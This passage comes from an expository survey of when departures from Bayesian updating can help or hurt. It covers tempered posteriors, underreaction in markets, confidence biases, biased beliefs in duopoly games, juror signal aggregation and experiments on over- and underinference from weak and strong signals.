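Considering two false accounts is sometimes better than being certain of either one. Suppose the test is ordinary, but the engineer thinks it is either lenient or strict, where a strict test passes 60% of sound machines and 10% of faulty ones. An engineer certain of either account would have an index of 0.035. One who considers both is undecided at 50% and has the full 0.223, because the two errors cancel.

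Doubts about a source can make a Bayesian look biased after one signal. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) describe an agent who is told how likely each signal is in each state, but puts only weight τ on this description and 1 − τ on an alternative. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. In their example, a text message asks for money. A family member would send it with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases. If the recipient gives 1% weight to a scam, which always asks for money, the ratio falls to 1.97 for the family member and 1.01 for the acquaintance.

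Noor and Yang show that this agent keeps every property of Bayesian updating on their list except the property that only relative probabilities matter. Jakobsen's coarse Bayesian and most other non-Bayesian rules keep that property but give up something else. Sensitivity to rare signals could therefore help distinguish distrust from a genuine failure to update.

Whether distrust slows learning depends on what the agent suspects. If the engineer wrongly thinks that one test result in ten is a coin toss, the engineer underreacts equally to passes and failures, and the index stays at 0.223. If the engineer instead suspects that one result in ten is an automatic pass, the index falls to 0.143.

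### How discarding detail can help

A misspecified agent can gain from a coarser version of the same signal, though a full Bayesian never does. Frick and colleagues give an example in which an overconfident agent sees a low, middle or high result.

| Result | True probabilities in states 1 and 2 | Believed probabilities | True ratio | Believed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
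| Middle | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| High | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Low or middle, combined | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The agent greatly exaggerates what a low result means. In state 1, the low results almost cancel out the evidence from the high ones, and the index is only 0.00009. If someone tells the agent only whether each result was high, the index rises to just over 0.013, so the agent learns more than a hundred times as fast.

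The low and middle results have nearly the same true ratio, so combining them loses little information. A full Bayesian's index would drop only from 0.0339 to 0.0338. Frick and colleagues split the effect of coarsening into the information lost, which is always harmful, and the change in the harm from misreading what remains. Compte's nurse did better by distinguishing quiet days from ordinary ones, because pooling them hid strong evidence, but the overconfident agent does better by pooling results because it misreads the difference between them.

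### Raising the likelihood to a power below 1

In the two-state examples, one state was true even if the agent was wrong about the signals, but statisticians often work with sets of models that are all false. Bayes' rule then tends towards the model closest to the truth, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, but that model may not lead to the best decision. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some non-Bayesian rules can outperform Bayes' rule in this situation.

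A popular remedy, which statisticians call tempering, is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. For two states, tempering raises every likelihood ratio to the same constant power, so it does not change the index, though it can still improve decisions.

Suppose a clerk enters each of the engineer's test results twice, and the engineer treats the entries as independent tests. After one 70% test in favor of a sound machine, the engineer calculates odds of 5.44 instead of 2.33. At γ = 0.8, where the threshold is 4, the engineer wrongly runs the machine, as the exaggerating engineer did at the same stakes. Taking the square root of the likelihood returns the odds to 2.33. This correction is exact here because every result was counted twice.

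Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a less obvious case. They simulated data by flipping a fair coin for each point. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is noise with mean zero, and on tails, the point is (0, 0). The best prediction of y is therefore zero at every x. A Bayesian fits polynomials of degree 0 to 50 to these data and wrongly assumes that the noise is equally large at every x.

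The flat line is among the candidates and has substantial prior probability. But as data accumulate, the posterior moves to polynomials of ever higher degree, which predict poorly. The points at (0, 0) cause this, even though they lie exactly on the correct line. With 100 data points, Bayes' rule performs well if it uses only the other points. It also performs well on all the points if the likelihood is raised to a power of about 0.4, which gives more weight to the prior and therefore to simpler curves.

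Standard Bayes fails in this example because it favors a mixture of many curves that gives the observed data higher probability than the flat line does, but whose average prediction of y is worse. Each curve has the same noise at every x, but the mixture can give narrow predictions near 0, where the curves agree, and wide predictions elsewhere. As Grünwald and van Ommen note, standard Bayes is fine for someone scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Tempering helps someone who needs accurate predictions of y, so its value depends on the decision.

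Their method for choosing the power, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order. For each candidate power, it draws curves at random from the current posterior and averages their logarithmic scores for predicting the next point. It selects the power with the best total. Scoring the curves separately removes the mixture's misleading advantage. Choosing the power by Bayesian methods did not temper enough, and cross-validation with a logarithmic score also failed. In their experiments, SafeBayes did almost as well as standard Bayes when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open whether the problem arises in real data.

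The gains may be confined to small samples. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that once a posterior has concentrated near the best-fitting model, all powers between any two fixed positive values give almost the same predictions. This holds even when every model is false. In simulations with a normal distribution, the predictions from powers between 0.01 and 100 soon became hard to tell apart. The power still mattered in small samples. For instance, an agent who ignores the prior and sees only failures will predict that success is impossible.

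These findings are compatible with Grünwald and van Ommen's. In the polynomial example, the posterior keeps spreading to more complex models instead of concentrating near the best one, so the theorem does not apply. When Grünwald and van Ommen used a single large model instead, standard Bayes recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model. Tempering is most useful during such a delay.

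An agent who chooses the likelihood's power from the data can also go wrong. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) studies linear regressions in which the model may leave out a relevant variable. When the model omits one, Bayesian cross-validation, which rewards good probabilistic predictions of held-out observations, picks a power that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. The likelihood of the whole sample then has about the same influence however large the sample is, so the posterior need not narrow around the best-fitting coefficients. This is probably because the model underestimates the noise, and a wide posterior compensates by widening the predictions. SafeBayes and cross-validation based on squared errors instead settled near a constant power.

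Ray and colleagues show that for learning to continue, the power must shrink more slowly than 1/n. The posterior then concentrates around the maximum-likelihood estimate, the coefficients that make the data most probable. If the power shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the difference between the posterior mean and that estimate becomes negligible compared with sampling error. An agent that tempers more strongly may predict well but keep noticeably biased beliefs about the coefficients.

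### Underreaction that keeps false models in play

Underreaction can also mean moving only part of the way from the old belief to the Bayesian one. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, studies an agent who updates by

new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × Bayesian posterior

where α is between 0 and 1. This looks similar to tempering but can have a very different effect in the long run.

In Massari's example, an outcome is up or down with equal probability in each period. Two agents consider only two models, in which up has probability 0.4 or 0.7. The first model is closer to the truth, so the Bayesian agent becomes certain of it and predicts 0.4 forever. The agent with α = 0.2 never settles on either model. Its prediction mostly stays between 0.4 and 0.6, so it is usually closer to the true probability of 0.5.

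To see why, suppose both agents are almost certain of the 0.4 model and then observe one up and one down. The Bayesian multiplies the small weight on the 0.7 model by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 after the up and by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 after the down, so the weight shrinks by a factor of 0.875. The underreacting agent moves a fifth as far each time, multiplying the weight by 1.15 and then by 0.9, so it grows by a factor of 1.035. With these smaller steps, the down no longer cancels the gain from the up. Raising the likelihood to a positive power would not make the weight grow, because any positive power of 0.875 is still below 1.

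The underreacting agent avoids certainty whenever α is below 2/3. In general, some mixture of the models must predict better than the best single model, and the agent must underreact strongly enough. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth and the Bayesian's predictions is 0.020 per period. For the underreacting agent, an approximation for small α puts the average divergence below 0.005.

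Massari places the two agents in a financial market, where more accurate traders gradually gain wealth from less accurate ones. When the conditions hold, the Bayesian loses everything in the long run. The underreacting trader never does, whatever the outcomes, because the probability it gave to the observed history is at least a fixed fraction of the probability the Bayesian gave. That fraction is the smallest prior probability raised to the power 1/α, which is 1/32 with even priors and α = 0.2. In that case, if both traders have logarithmic utility and start with equal consumption, the underreacting trader's consumption cannot fall below 1/32 of the Bayesian's. If one of the models is true, both traders learn it and survive.

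Survival in a market is a different standard from welfare in a given decision. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the next outcome is up. At a price of 0.45 the ticket is a good buy, but a Bayesian who predicts 0.4 never buys it, while the underreacting agent usually does. At a price of 0.52 the Bayesian is right never to buy, while the underreacting agent sometimes buys because its prediction has drifted too high. So the Bayesian can have higher welfare in some decisions even though its predictions are less accurate overall.

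Strong underreaction also slows recovery from a poor initial belief. A Bayesian who is initially 99% sure of the 0.7 model takes roughly 70 periods to reach even odds between the models. An agent with the same initial belief and α = 0.01 takes more than 2,000. An agent with a small α will eventually stay closer to 0.5 than one with α = 0.2, but it may not live long enough to benefit.

The underreacting trader's advantage would disappear if the Bayesian's list of models included every probability between 0.4 and 0.7, because the Bayesian would then learn the true 0.5. Massari replies that a larger list slows learning. If the truth is one of the two original models, the underreacting trader with the short list drives out a Bayesian who considers the whole range. It may also be impossible to construct the missing models when the candidates are as different as a regression and a machine-learning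 algorithm. And a Bayesian assigns probability 1 to the truth being on the original list, so sees no reason to extend it.

Massari acknowledges that the underreacting agent's forecasts of whole sequences are also formally Bayesian, but with respect to models that change with the history and differ from the ones the agent was given. Working out these models directly would be nearly impossible. The simple averaging rule reproduces their predictions without the agent having to know them.

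An agent who suspects that all of its models are wrong could instead keep Bayes' rule and choose more cautiously. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) models an agent who hedges against the possibility that none of its models is true, and hedges less when one of them has fit past observations well. The agent's behaviour can then cycle, as it relies more on a model that fits well and becomes cautious again when that model later fails.

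## What changes when beliefs affect payoffs or other players?

The proof that no rule beats full Bayesian updating assumes that beliefs affect payoffs only through the agent's choice of action. But if confidence makes a lawyer argue better, or makes a firm's competitor give way, the agent's belief also affects what each action is worth. An agent with an accurate belief still picks the better action, but both actions may be worth less than they would be to an agent with a false belief.

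### Confidence that improves performance

*Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2004) models a lawyer who can accept or decline each case in a series. A win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0. Accepting a case has a cost between 0 and 1, such as the value of routine work the lawyer could do instead. The lawyer knows this cost in advance and accepts the case if they believe their chance of winning is at least as high as the cost.

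The true chance of winning rises with confidence, which depends on the share of past cases that the lawyer remembers winning. Call this share m, and suppose the true chance is r = 0.4 + 0.2m. With an accurate memory, m settles at the true success rate, so m = 0.4 + 0.2m, which gives 0.5. Now suppose the lawyer blames a share h of all losses on freak circumstances and forgets them. The remembered success rate becomes

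m = r / [r + (1 − h)(1 − r)]

In the long run, m and r satisfy both equations, and the lawyer's belief approaches m. If all costs are equally likely, welfare per case offered is rm − m²/2, because the lawyer accepts a share m of the cases, wins a share r of those, and pays costs that average m²/2 over all offers.

| Share of losses forgotten | Remembered success rate | True success rate | Welfare |
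|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.125 |
| 20% | 57% | 51% | 0.130 |
| 43% | 67% | 53% | 0.133 |
| 74% | 83% | 57% | 0.125 |
| 90% | 93% | 59% | 0.112 |

A lawyer who forgets a fifth of losses wins 51.4% of cases instead of 50%. This adds 0.0069 to welfare on the cases an accurate lawyer would also accept. The optimistic lawyer also accepts some costlier cases. A few of these are worth taking at the higher win rate and add 0.0001, but the rest are not and subtract 0.0015.

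Compte and Postlewaite prove that some bias of this kind always helps if confidence affects performance. When the lawyer's belief is accurate, the costliest case she accepts is worth its cost. A slightly optimistic lawyer accepts a few more cases and loses very little on each, so the loss is proportional to the square of the bias. Her added confidence improves her performance on every case she accepts, so the gain is proportional to the bias itself and exceeds the loss when the bias is small enough.

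By the usual measure of welfare, this lawyer does better in the long run than an accurate one. While the lawyer is still learning, the bias may help or hurt, depending on whether the initial belief was too low or too high.

The lawyer gains from feeling confident but loses from letting that confidence guide the choice of cases. If a colleague with accurate beliefs chose the cases for the lawyer who forgets 43% of losses, welfare would be 0.142 instead of 0.133. A lawyer working alone could try to get the same benefit by lowering the remembered success rate before each choice. Compte and Postlewaite suggest that doing this would remind the lawyer of the forgotten losses and weaken the lawyer's confidence. If the lawyer lowers the rate by a fixed proportion, a bias slightly larger than the correction still raises welfare.

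One objection is that people would learn to correct for a useful bias, just as someone who sets a watch fast to avoid being late soon learns to allow for it. Compte and Postlewaite reply that their bias is unconscious and that feedback is often ambiguous, so a lawyer who loses a case can usually find some excuse. They also cite studies showing that state of mind affects performance, but by their own account only about half of these support the link with past experience that the model needs. Others show, for example, that people react faster after watching a cheerful video.

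### Enjoying good prospects in advance

A belief can also be pleasant in itself. In Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005), people are happier now if they expect good things later. The best beliefs maximise a person's average happiness over time, including the happiness from anticipation. Brunnermeier and Parker calculate this average with the true probabilities, so optimists still bear the results of their bad decisions.

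In the first example, with γ = 0.6, even prior odds and one 70% test, a fully Bayesian engineer both expects and receives 0.35 on average. Suppose well-being is the average of the payoff the engineer expects when choosing and the payoff the engineer then receives. Well-being is then highest when the engineer is certain that the machine is faulty, whatever the test shows. This engineer always repairs, expects 0.60 and receives 0.30 on average, so well-being is 0.45 instead of 0.35. But welfare, which counts only the payoff received, falls from 0.35 to 0.30, the same as under the prior-only rule.

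Anticipation is the only reason for the distortion. Brunnermeier and Parker show that in their basic model any change in actions caused by a false belief lowers well-being, and that accurate beliefs become best again if well-being leaves out anticipation and memory. The optimist therefore beats the Bayesian only on a measure that includes such feelings. Brunnermeier and Parker defend this measure by arguing that the usual standard is inconsistent, because it assumes that people care about the future when they plan but get no pleasure or pain from thinking about it. If these feelings matter to people, there is a good case for counting them.

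Such beliefs can do considerable harm when many people hold them. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, an asset pays 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 1.2 otherwise, for an average of 1. For every buyer, someone else must bet against it. If everyone has accurate beliefs, the price is 1 and nobody takes either side. With optimal expectations, the price is 0.986. Some people convince themselves that the asset will do well and buy it, while others convince themselves that it will do badly and bet against it, so both groups take risks they could have avoided.

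Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, limit optimism in another way. Their agent chooses a belief and an action together to maximise the payoff it expects, minus a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. For one common penalty, based on squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, the agent ranks actions by

average payoff + variance / (4δ)

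where δ is the weight on the penalty, provided it is large enough. The agent therefore seeks risk. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the agent can take either 0.5 for certain or a lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.4. The lottery has a variance of 0.24 and so scores 0.52. The agent comes to believe that the chance of winning is 64%, takes the lottery and gives up 0.1 in true expected payoff. The penalty measures only how far the belief has moved, so it does not rise when the belief leads to an expensive mistake.

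These preferences can also make information harmful. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of being ill. Good health is worth 1 and untreated illness 0, and well-being is again the average of what the patient expects and what happens. Without a test, the patient can feel certain of being healthy, which gives an average well-being of (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. A perfect test makes denial impossible for those who are ill, so without treatment average well-being falls to 0.70. If treated patients have health worth t, average well-being with the test is 0.7 + 0.3t, so the test is worth having only when t is above 0.5.

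*Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning* (Deimen and Rivera Mora, 2026) examines when more information can lower an agent's expected payoff. In the model, one part of the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses a belief for another part, which acts on it. If the first part can choose any belief, more information never lowers the agent's expected payoff. If its choice is limited, more information is sure to be harmless in every problem only if ruling out states never removes an available belief. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents don't meet this condition, because they cannot believe in a state that the evidence has ruled out. A more informative test still never hurts them if none of its results rules out a state, because the same beliefs are then available after every result.

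### Confidence in place of willpower

Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, consider people who plan to work hard but give too much weight to the present when the time comes. Suppose a project takes effort worth 0.3 and later yields 1 if it succeeds. In advance, a person judges it worth doing if the chance of success is above 30%. When it is time to start, they give the later payoff only half its weight, so they start only if they believe the chance is above 60%.

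Suppose a person's chance of success is either 50% or 90%, depending on ability, and both are equally likely. Without information about their ability, the person estimates the chance at 70%, starts the project and gains 0.40 on average. Someone who learns their ability first will start only if it is high, and the average gain falls to 0.30. But ignorance can also lower the average gain. If low ability instead means a 10% chance of success and one person in four has it, the average gain is 0.40 without information and 0.45 with it, because people with low ability avoid a project that will probably fail.

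Bénabou and Tirole use this trade-off to explain why people avoid feedback, or prepare badly for a test so that the result will reveal little about them. They also show that, if confidence is the only consideration and one person prefers not to learn their ability, anyone with higher initial confidence will too.

Unlike Compte and Postlewaite's lawyer, these people remain Bayesian. They can make themselves more likely to forget bad news, but they know this and allow for it. Someone who always forgets bad news therefore learns nothing from having no memory of any. Suppose four people in five have a 50% chance of success and the rest, who have high ability, have a 90% chance. A person with high ability who always forgets bad news can only estimate their chance at the average, 58%, and so doesn't start. If people remembered bad news accurately, those with high ability would start, and the average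 gain would be 0.12 instead of zero.

Welfare here is the value of the outcome as the person judges it in advance. The same person would judge it differently when facing the effort, so using the earlier judgment also needs a defence. If we accept that judgment, confidence corrects an error in how the person acts, much as exaggeration protected the engineer against later mistakes. A person who doubled every estimated chance, capped at 100%, would start exactly when the true chance was above 30%. A person with accurate beliefs and enough willpower would do just as well.

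### A mistake that a rival can see

In games, a false belief can raise an agent's payoff even if the agent has full willpower and gets no pleasure from the belief. A standard example is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose their outputs at the same time. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If a firm expects its rival to produce q, its best output is (12 − q)/2. With correct beliefs, each firm produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

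Now suppose one firm believes that the price is 15 minus total output, and its rival knows this. The biased firm produces (15 − q)/2, where q is the rival's output, while the rival still uses the correct formula. Both formulas hold only when the biased firm produces 6 and the rival produces 3. The price falls to 3, but the biased firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

The biased firm gains because its rival cuts output. If the rival knew nothing of the mistake and still produced 4, the biased firm would produce 5.5 at a price of 2.5 and earn only 13.75. With its rival's output fixed, the firm faces an ordinary decision problem, so the proof of optimality applies and the bias cannot help.

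The rival does not need to know why the firm produces so much. If it responds only to the firm's latest output, it cuts its own production from 4 to 3.25 after seeing 5.5, and the two firms then move towards 6 and 3. A firm with correct beliefs could also earn 18 if it could commit to producing 6. But the rival would have no reason to believe a non-binding promise, because a firm with correct beliefs would prefer to produce 4.5 once the rival had settled on 3. The biased firm does not need a commitment because it thinks 6 is best.

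If both firms can be biased and each knows the other's belief, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The next table shows the payoffs of the firm on the left.

| | Rival has the correct belief | Rival believes 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has the correct belief | 16 | 9 |
| Firm believes 15 | 18 | 10 |

Each firm earns more with the false belief, whatever the other believes, but when both hold it, both earn less than if both were correct. If firms cannot see each other's beliefs, the false belief loses its advantage. A single unbiased firm among biased firms that each expect their rivals to produce 5 would then earn 12.25, while the biased firms earn 10 when they compete with each other.

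*Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Albert Kyle and Albert Wang, 1997) models two traders who have private information about an asset, one of whom overestimates how accurate that information is. The overconfident trader trades more aggressively, and the rival, who knows this, trades less because heavy trading moves the price against both of them. The overconfident trader can therefore earn more than a rational one would. For some parameter values, two investment funds would each choose to hire an overconfident manager, although both would earn more if both hired rational ones.

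Yuval Heller and Eyal Winter built a general theory of such biases in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020). Each player chooses the best response to a distorted belief about the other's strategy, and in equilibrium neither could gain from a different distortion. In the duopoly, overestimating demand by 3 has the same effect as underestimating the rival's output by 3. If errors must be constant amounts, neither firm can gain by changing its error when both underestimate the rival's output by 2.4, and each then earns 11.52.

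In other games, mutual bias can help both sides. Suppose two firms choose prices instead of outputs, and each sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. With correct beliefs, both charge 4 and earn 32. If one firm thinks the 12 is 13 and the other knows this, both raise their prices. The biased firm earns 32.1 and its rival 33.1. If both make the same mistake, each earns 33.2. Optimism again raises the biased firm's profit because the rival responds to it, but here the rival responds by raising its price, which benefits both firms at their customers' expense.

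### Which wrong models survive selection

The firm that believes the intercept is 15 expects a price of 6 but sees a price of 3, so it should eventually notice its mistake. A bias is more likely to last if the agent can explain the evidence without giving up the bias. He and Libgober (2025), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, study agents who learn from data but consider only a restricted set of explanations. In their model, agents can tell which group an opponent belongs to, and groups that earn higher true payoffs grow.

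Suppose one firm in the duopoly wrongly thinks that each extra unit of output lowers the price by only 0.5, but learns the demand intercept from the prices it sees. When it produces 6, its rival produces 3 and the price is 3, it infers an intercept of 7.5. Its model then predicts the price exactly, and 6 is its best output under that model. The firm earns 18 and sees no sign of its error.

This firm also adapts when demand changes. If the true intercept rises to 24, two correct firms earn 64 each. The firm that misjudges the slope now infers an intercept of 15, produces 12 and earns 72. A firm that has the slope right but always believes the intercept is 15 produces only 2 and earns 22. He and Libgober prove that, under certain conditions, a biased group can displace correct learners across a range of games only if its members can draw different conclusions in different games.

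Learning can also make a group's success depend on its size. With fixed beliefs, a group that does better against every type of opponent does better whatever the population's makeup. He and Libgober show that this can fail when biased agents learn. Members of a small biased group mostly meet outsiders, and the data from those meetings may lead them to harmful beliefs. If the group becomes large, its members mostly meet each other and may reach beliefs that serve them better. In another application, some players assume that an opponent behaves the same way across several different decisions. These players can enter a population of correct learners and then coexist with them.

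*Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), an earlier version of He and Libgober's paper, shows that when agents decide alone, with no opponent to influence, correct learners do at least as well as misspecified ones in the long run, except when the data cannot distinguish between explanations. The slow learning that Frick and colleagues found among uncertain agents is consistent with this result, because those agents also learn the state eventually.

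A wrong model may still survive among such agents if it competes only with slightly different models. In *Which Misperceptions Persist?* (2023), Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani study generations of agents who learn from their predecessors' data. Models that lead to better actions become more common. A new model may fit the data better but not spread because it leads to a worse action. A model's survival is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate, or even that it is the best model for its users.

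### When jurors combine evidence badly

Beliefs about other people can also make a departure from Bayes' rule more harmful. Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, asked students how likely a newborn is to have a very rare genetic trait after testing positive on two independent tests. The trait is present in 70% of newborns who test positive on one test and 20% of those who test positive on the other.

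If one newborn in a hundred has the trait, the answer is 98.3%. Raising the odds from 1/99 to 7/3 takes a likelihood ratio of 231, and raising them to 1/4 takes one of 24.75. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives about 58 to 1. Neither test is weak evidence in the sense used for censoring, although each alone leaves considerable doubt. The 93 students who answered this version earned nothing extra for a good answer. Only 3% gave a figure close enough to count as correct, while a fifth averaged the two percentages, 14% multiplied them and 14% chose the larger.

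Piccione and Rubinstein then apply these rules to a jury of two. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.1, and each juror sees an independent signal that is right 90% of the time. The court convicts only if both jurors vote guilty. Each juror gets 1 if the court convicts a guilty defendant, 8 if it acquits an innocent one, and 0 otherwise. A juror therefore prefers conviction only if the probability of guilt is above 8/9.

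One signal of guilt raises the probability of guilt only to one half. But a juror's vote matters only if the other juror votes guilty, so a Bayesian juror who sees a guilty signal votes as if the other juror has seen one too. Two such signals raise the probability to 0.9, just enough to convict. If both jurors vote according to their signals, the court convicts 81% of guilty defendants and 1% of innocent ones. Jurors who instead average the probabilities implied by each signal, or take the larger one, stay at one half, so in equilibrium the court never convicts anyone.

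The verdicts change a great deal, but the jurors' average payoff falls only from 7.209 to 7.200, because the evidence barely justified conviction. Large juries can lose more. If conviction still needs a unanimous vote and some signals are strong enough, a large Bayesian jury almost always reaches the right verdict, while a large jury of averagers almost never convicts. Jurors who take the larger probability convict almost every guilty defendant, but they also convict just enough innocent ones to cancel the benefit (about 1.4% of them, with the same prior and payoffs).

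Even if some jurors are Bayesian, a large jury with a fixed share of averagers almost never convicts, because a unanimous verdict needs the averagers' votes too. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that real jurors may not reason about when their vote matters, and that people may combine their own evidence with other people's votes differently from how they combine two medical tests.

Averaging can also prevent a society from learning. In another of their models, each newcomer sees a private signal, asks one existing member for an opinion and averages the two probabilities. If everyone were Bayesian instead, a society in which everyone knew the truth could stay that way. But if everyone averages and signals are wrong a third of the time, a third of the population will always think the false state is more likely.

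## Do people's departures from Bayes' rule resemble the useful ones?

Some biases can make up for a limitation. An agent that misjudges the strength of evidence should shrink its estimates towards a typical strength, and an agent with a small memory should often ignore weak signals. Experiments provide good evidence on whether people do these things, but much less on whether people benefit, because most measure beliefs and not the results of decisions.

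### Responses to a single signal

In the standard experiment, a participant knows the contents of two bags of coloured chips, sees a chip from one of them and says how likely each bag is. Daniel Benjamin surveyed these experiments in 2019 and concluded that "Underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias". But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) point out in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that none of the 21 papers Benjamin covered on such problems used signals that were individually right less than 60% of the time. Benjamin also found that underinference was worse for more accurate signals, so the bias might reverse for weak ones.

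To find out, Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 people online in 2021. In each of 12 rounds, a computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed one card from it. The participants knew how many spades and diamonds each deck held. In the main treatment, the card pointed to the right deck between 50.5% and 95.3% of the time, depending on the round. The average responses closely follow

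ln(perceived likelihood ratio) = 0.88 × [ln(true likelihood ratio)]^0.76

Both numbers would be 1 for a Bayesian, and the exponent would be 0 for someone who noticed only which deck a card favoured. The next table shows the formula's results for several signals, with even prior odds.

| Signal is right | True likelihood ratio | Perceived likelihood ratio | Probability the person states |
|---|---|---|---|
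| 51% | 1.04 | 1.08 | 52% |
| 55% | 1.22 | 1.30 | 56% |
| 64% | 1.78 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 70% | 2.33 | 2.17 | 68% |
| 90% | 9.00 | 4.96 | 83% |
| 95% | 19.00 | 7.38 | 88% |

The error changes sign when signals are right 64% of the time. Augenblick and colleagues also varied the prior in a second experiment, with another 500 people in 2024. The exponent was 0.61, and the error changed sign at 68%. People gave the prior slightly too little weight. In one estimate, the weight on its log odds was about 0.94, which would make a prior of 25% count as 26%.

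A third experiment replaced the cards with basketball. Five hundred fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each of four possessions in each quarter of a game. Augenblick and colleagues compared these estimates with those of a calculator based on past games. A basket late in the game is much stronger evidence about the winner than an early one. The fans gave events in the first quarter about 1.6 times the correct weight and events in the last quarter less than two thirds of the correct weight. The exponent was only 0.41, so people may be even less sensitive to the strength of evidence when nobody gives them exact numbers.

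These results fit the shrinkage model well. Almost everyone moved in the right direction but people disagreed about how far to move, as they would if they saw the direction clearly but had to guess the strength. The pattern was also more pronounced among people who gave more erratic answers, had less practice or scored lower on a short reasoning test. Their guesses were presumably noisier, and noisier guesses should be shrunk more.

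However, participants in the card experiment shrank towards a strength that was too low for its problems. An agent who shrinks correctly understates some signals and overstates others, but gets the average strength right. If the 16 strengths in the main treatment were equally common, the true log likelihood ratio averaged 0.97, while the formula gives an average perceived value of 0.78. The participants may have learned to expect such a low strength in everyday life, where much of the evidence is weak.

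Augenblick and colleagues looked for the same pattern in betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the correct belief. Their test compares the squared change in a belief p with the reduction in uncertainty, measured by the fall in p(1 − p). A 70% test moves the engineer's belief from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3. The squared change is 0.04, and p(1 − p) also falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. For a Bayesian with correct beliefs, the two quantities are equal on average whatever the signals are, so excess movement is a sign of overreaction.

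The data covered about 260,000 sporting events and more than 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. The probabilities implied by an option's price moved more than uncertainty fell when the option had months to run, but tended to move less than uncertainty fell from about ten days before expiry. News usually reveals little about share prices months ahead and much more about prices in a few days, so this pattern matches overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones. The evidence is less direct than in the experiments, because time to expiry is only a proxy for signal strength and option prices also reflect attitudes to risk. Adjusting for risk made little difference.

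### More than two possibilities

Most of the models and experiments so far have two states. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, varied the number of states (the possible bags) from 2 to 11, with 3,856 participants. On average, people underreacted with two equally likely bags but overreacted with three, and the overreaction was greatest with eleven.

Ba and colleagues measured how far a person's estimate of the share of red balls in a bag moved after one draw. Suppose one bag is 70% red and the other 30%. A red ball should raise the expected share from 50% to 58%. If there are also bags that are 40%, 50% and 60% red, the expected share should rise only to 54%. Someone who moved to 56% in both cases would underreact with two bags and overreact with five.

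Weak sensitivity to the problem is only a partial explanation. After seeing a red ball, people also put too much probability on the reddest bag and too little on the intermediate ones. Ba and colleagues attribute this to limited attention, which people focus on the bag that best fits the draw. When the experimenters restricted attention further, overreaction increased. A model with both limited attention and imprecise processing captured 92% of the predictable variation in complex problems, while one with imprecise processing alone captured 36%.

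How people depart from Bayes' rule also depends on the kind of question. In Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, people underreacted to a signal when they inferred the state from it, but tended to overreact when they revised a forecast in the same environment. One exponent therefore cannot describe how a person uses evidence in general.

One of Ba and colleagues' results conflicts with the models of small memory. When one of two bags had a prior probability of 70%, people overreacted to signals against it and underreacted to signals for it. Wilson's agent, and Jehiel and Steiner's, do the opposite and show confirmation bias. But those agents have formed their view from evidence they no longer remember, whereas the participants had just read the prior on a screen. The result is evidence against a general tendency to favour the more likely state, but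 it doesn't show how people treat opinions they have built up over time.

### Do people ignore weak signals?

Compte's agent with a censoring threshold of 1.5 would stay at 50% after any card that was right less than 60% of the time, but participants in the card experiment reacted even to the weakest cards, and exaggerated those the most in relative terms. Ba and colleagues also found overreaction to a signal that was right 51% of the time. However, when the two decks were identical, so that the card was completely uninformative, 96% of people answered exactly 50%.

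This conflicts only partly with the theory. An agent on Compte's ladder also overreacts to weak evidence until it starts to censor, and the participants behaved somewhat like that agent. The resemblance is loose, because an agent who uses only the direction of evidence would give the same answer after a 51% signal as after a 95% one, while the participants answered 52% and 88%.

The experiments also remove the main reason to censor, because a participant sees one card, has to answer a question about it and has no earlier evidence to protect. Augenblick and colleagues assume that people pay attention to the signal, but accept that people may ignore very weak information outside such tasks. In daily life, for example, nobody asks a nurse to revise a belief about the moon after each quiet night. People could therefore exaggerate a weak signal they are shown and still overlook similar signals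 in daily life, though these experiments provide evidence only of the exaggeration.

A further treatment is harder to reconcile with deliberate censoring. In the 2023 working paper on the card experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three signals of varying strength. Participants bought more weak signals and fewer strong ones than would have maximised their payoffs. Someone who had learned to disregard weak evidence would have little reason to pay for it. People may still censor weak evidence unintentionally, by failing to notice it.

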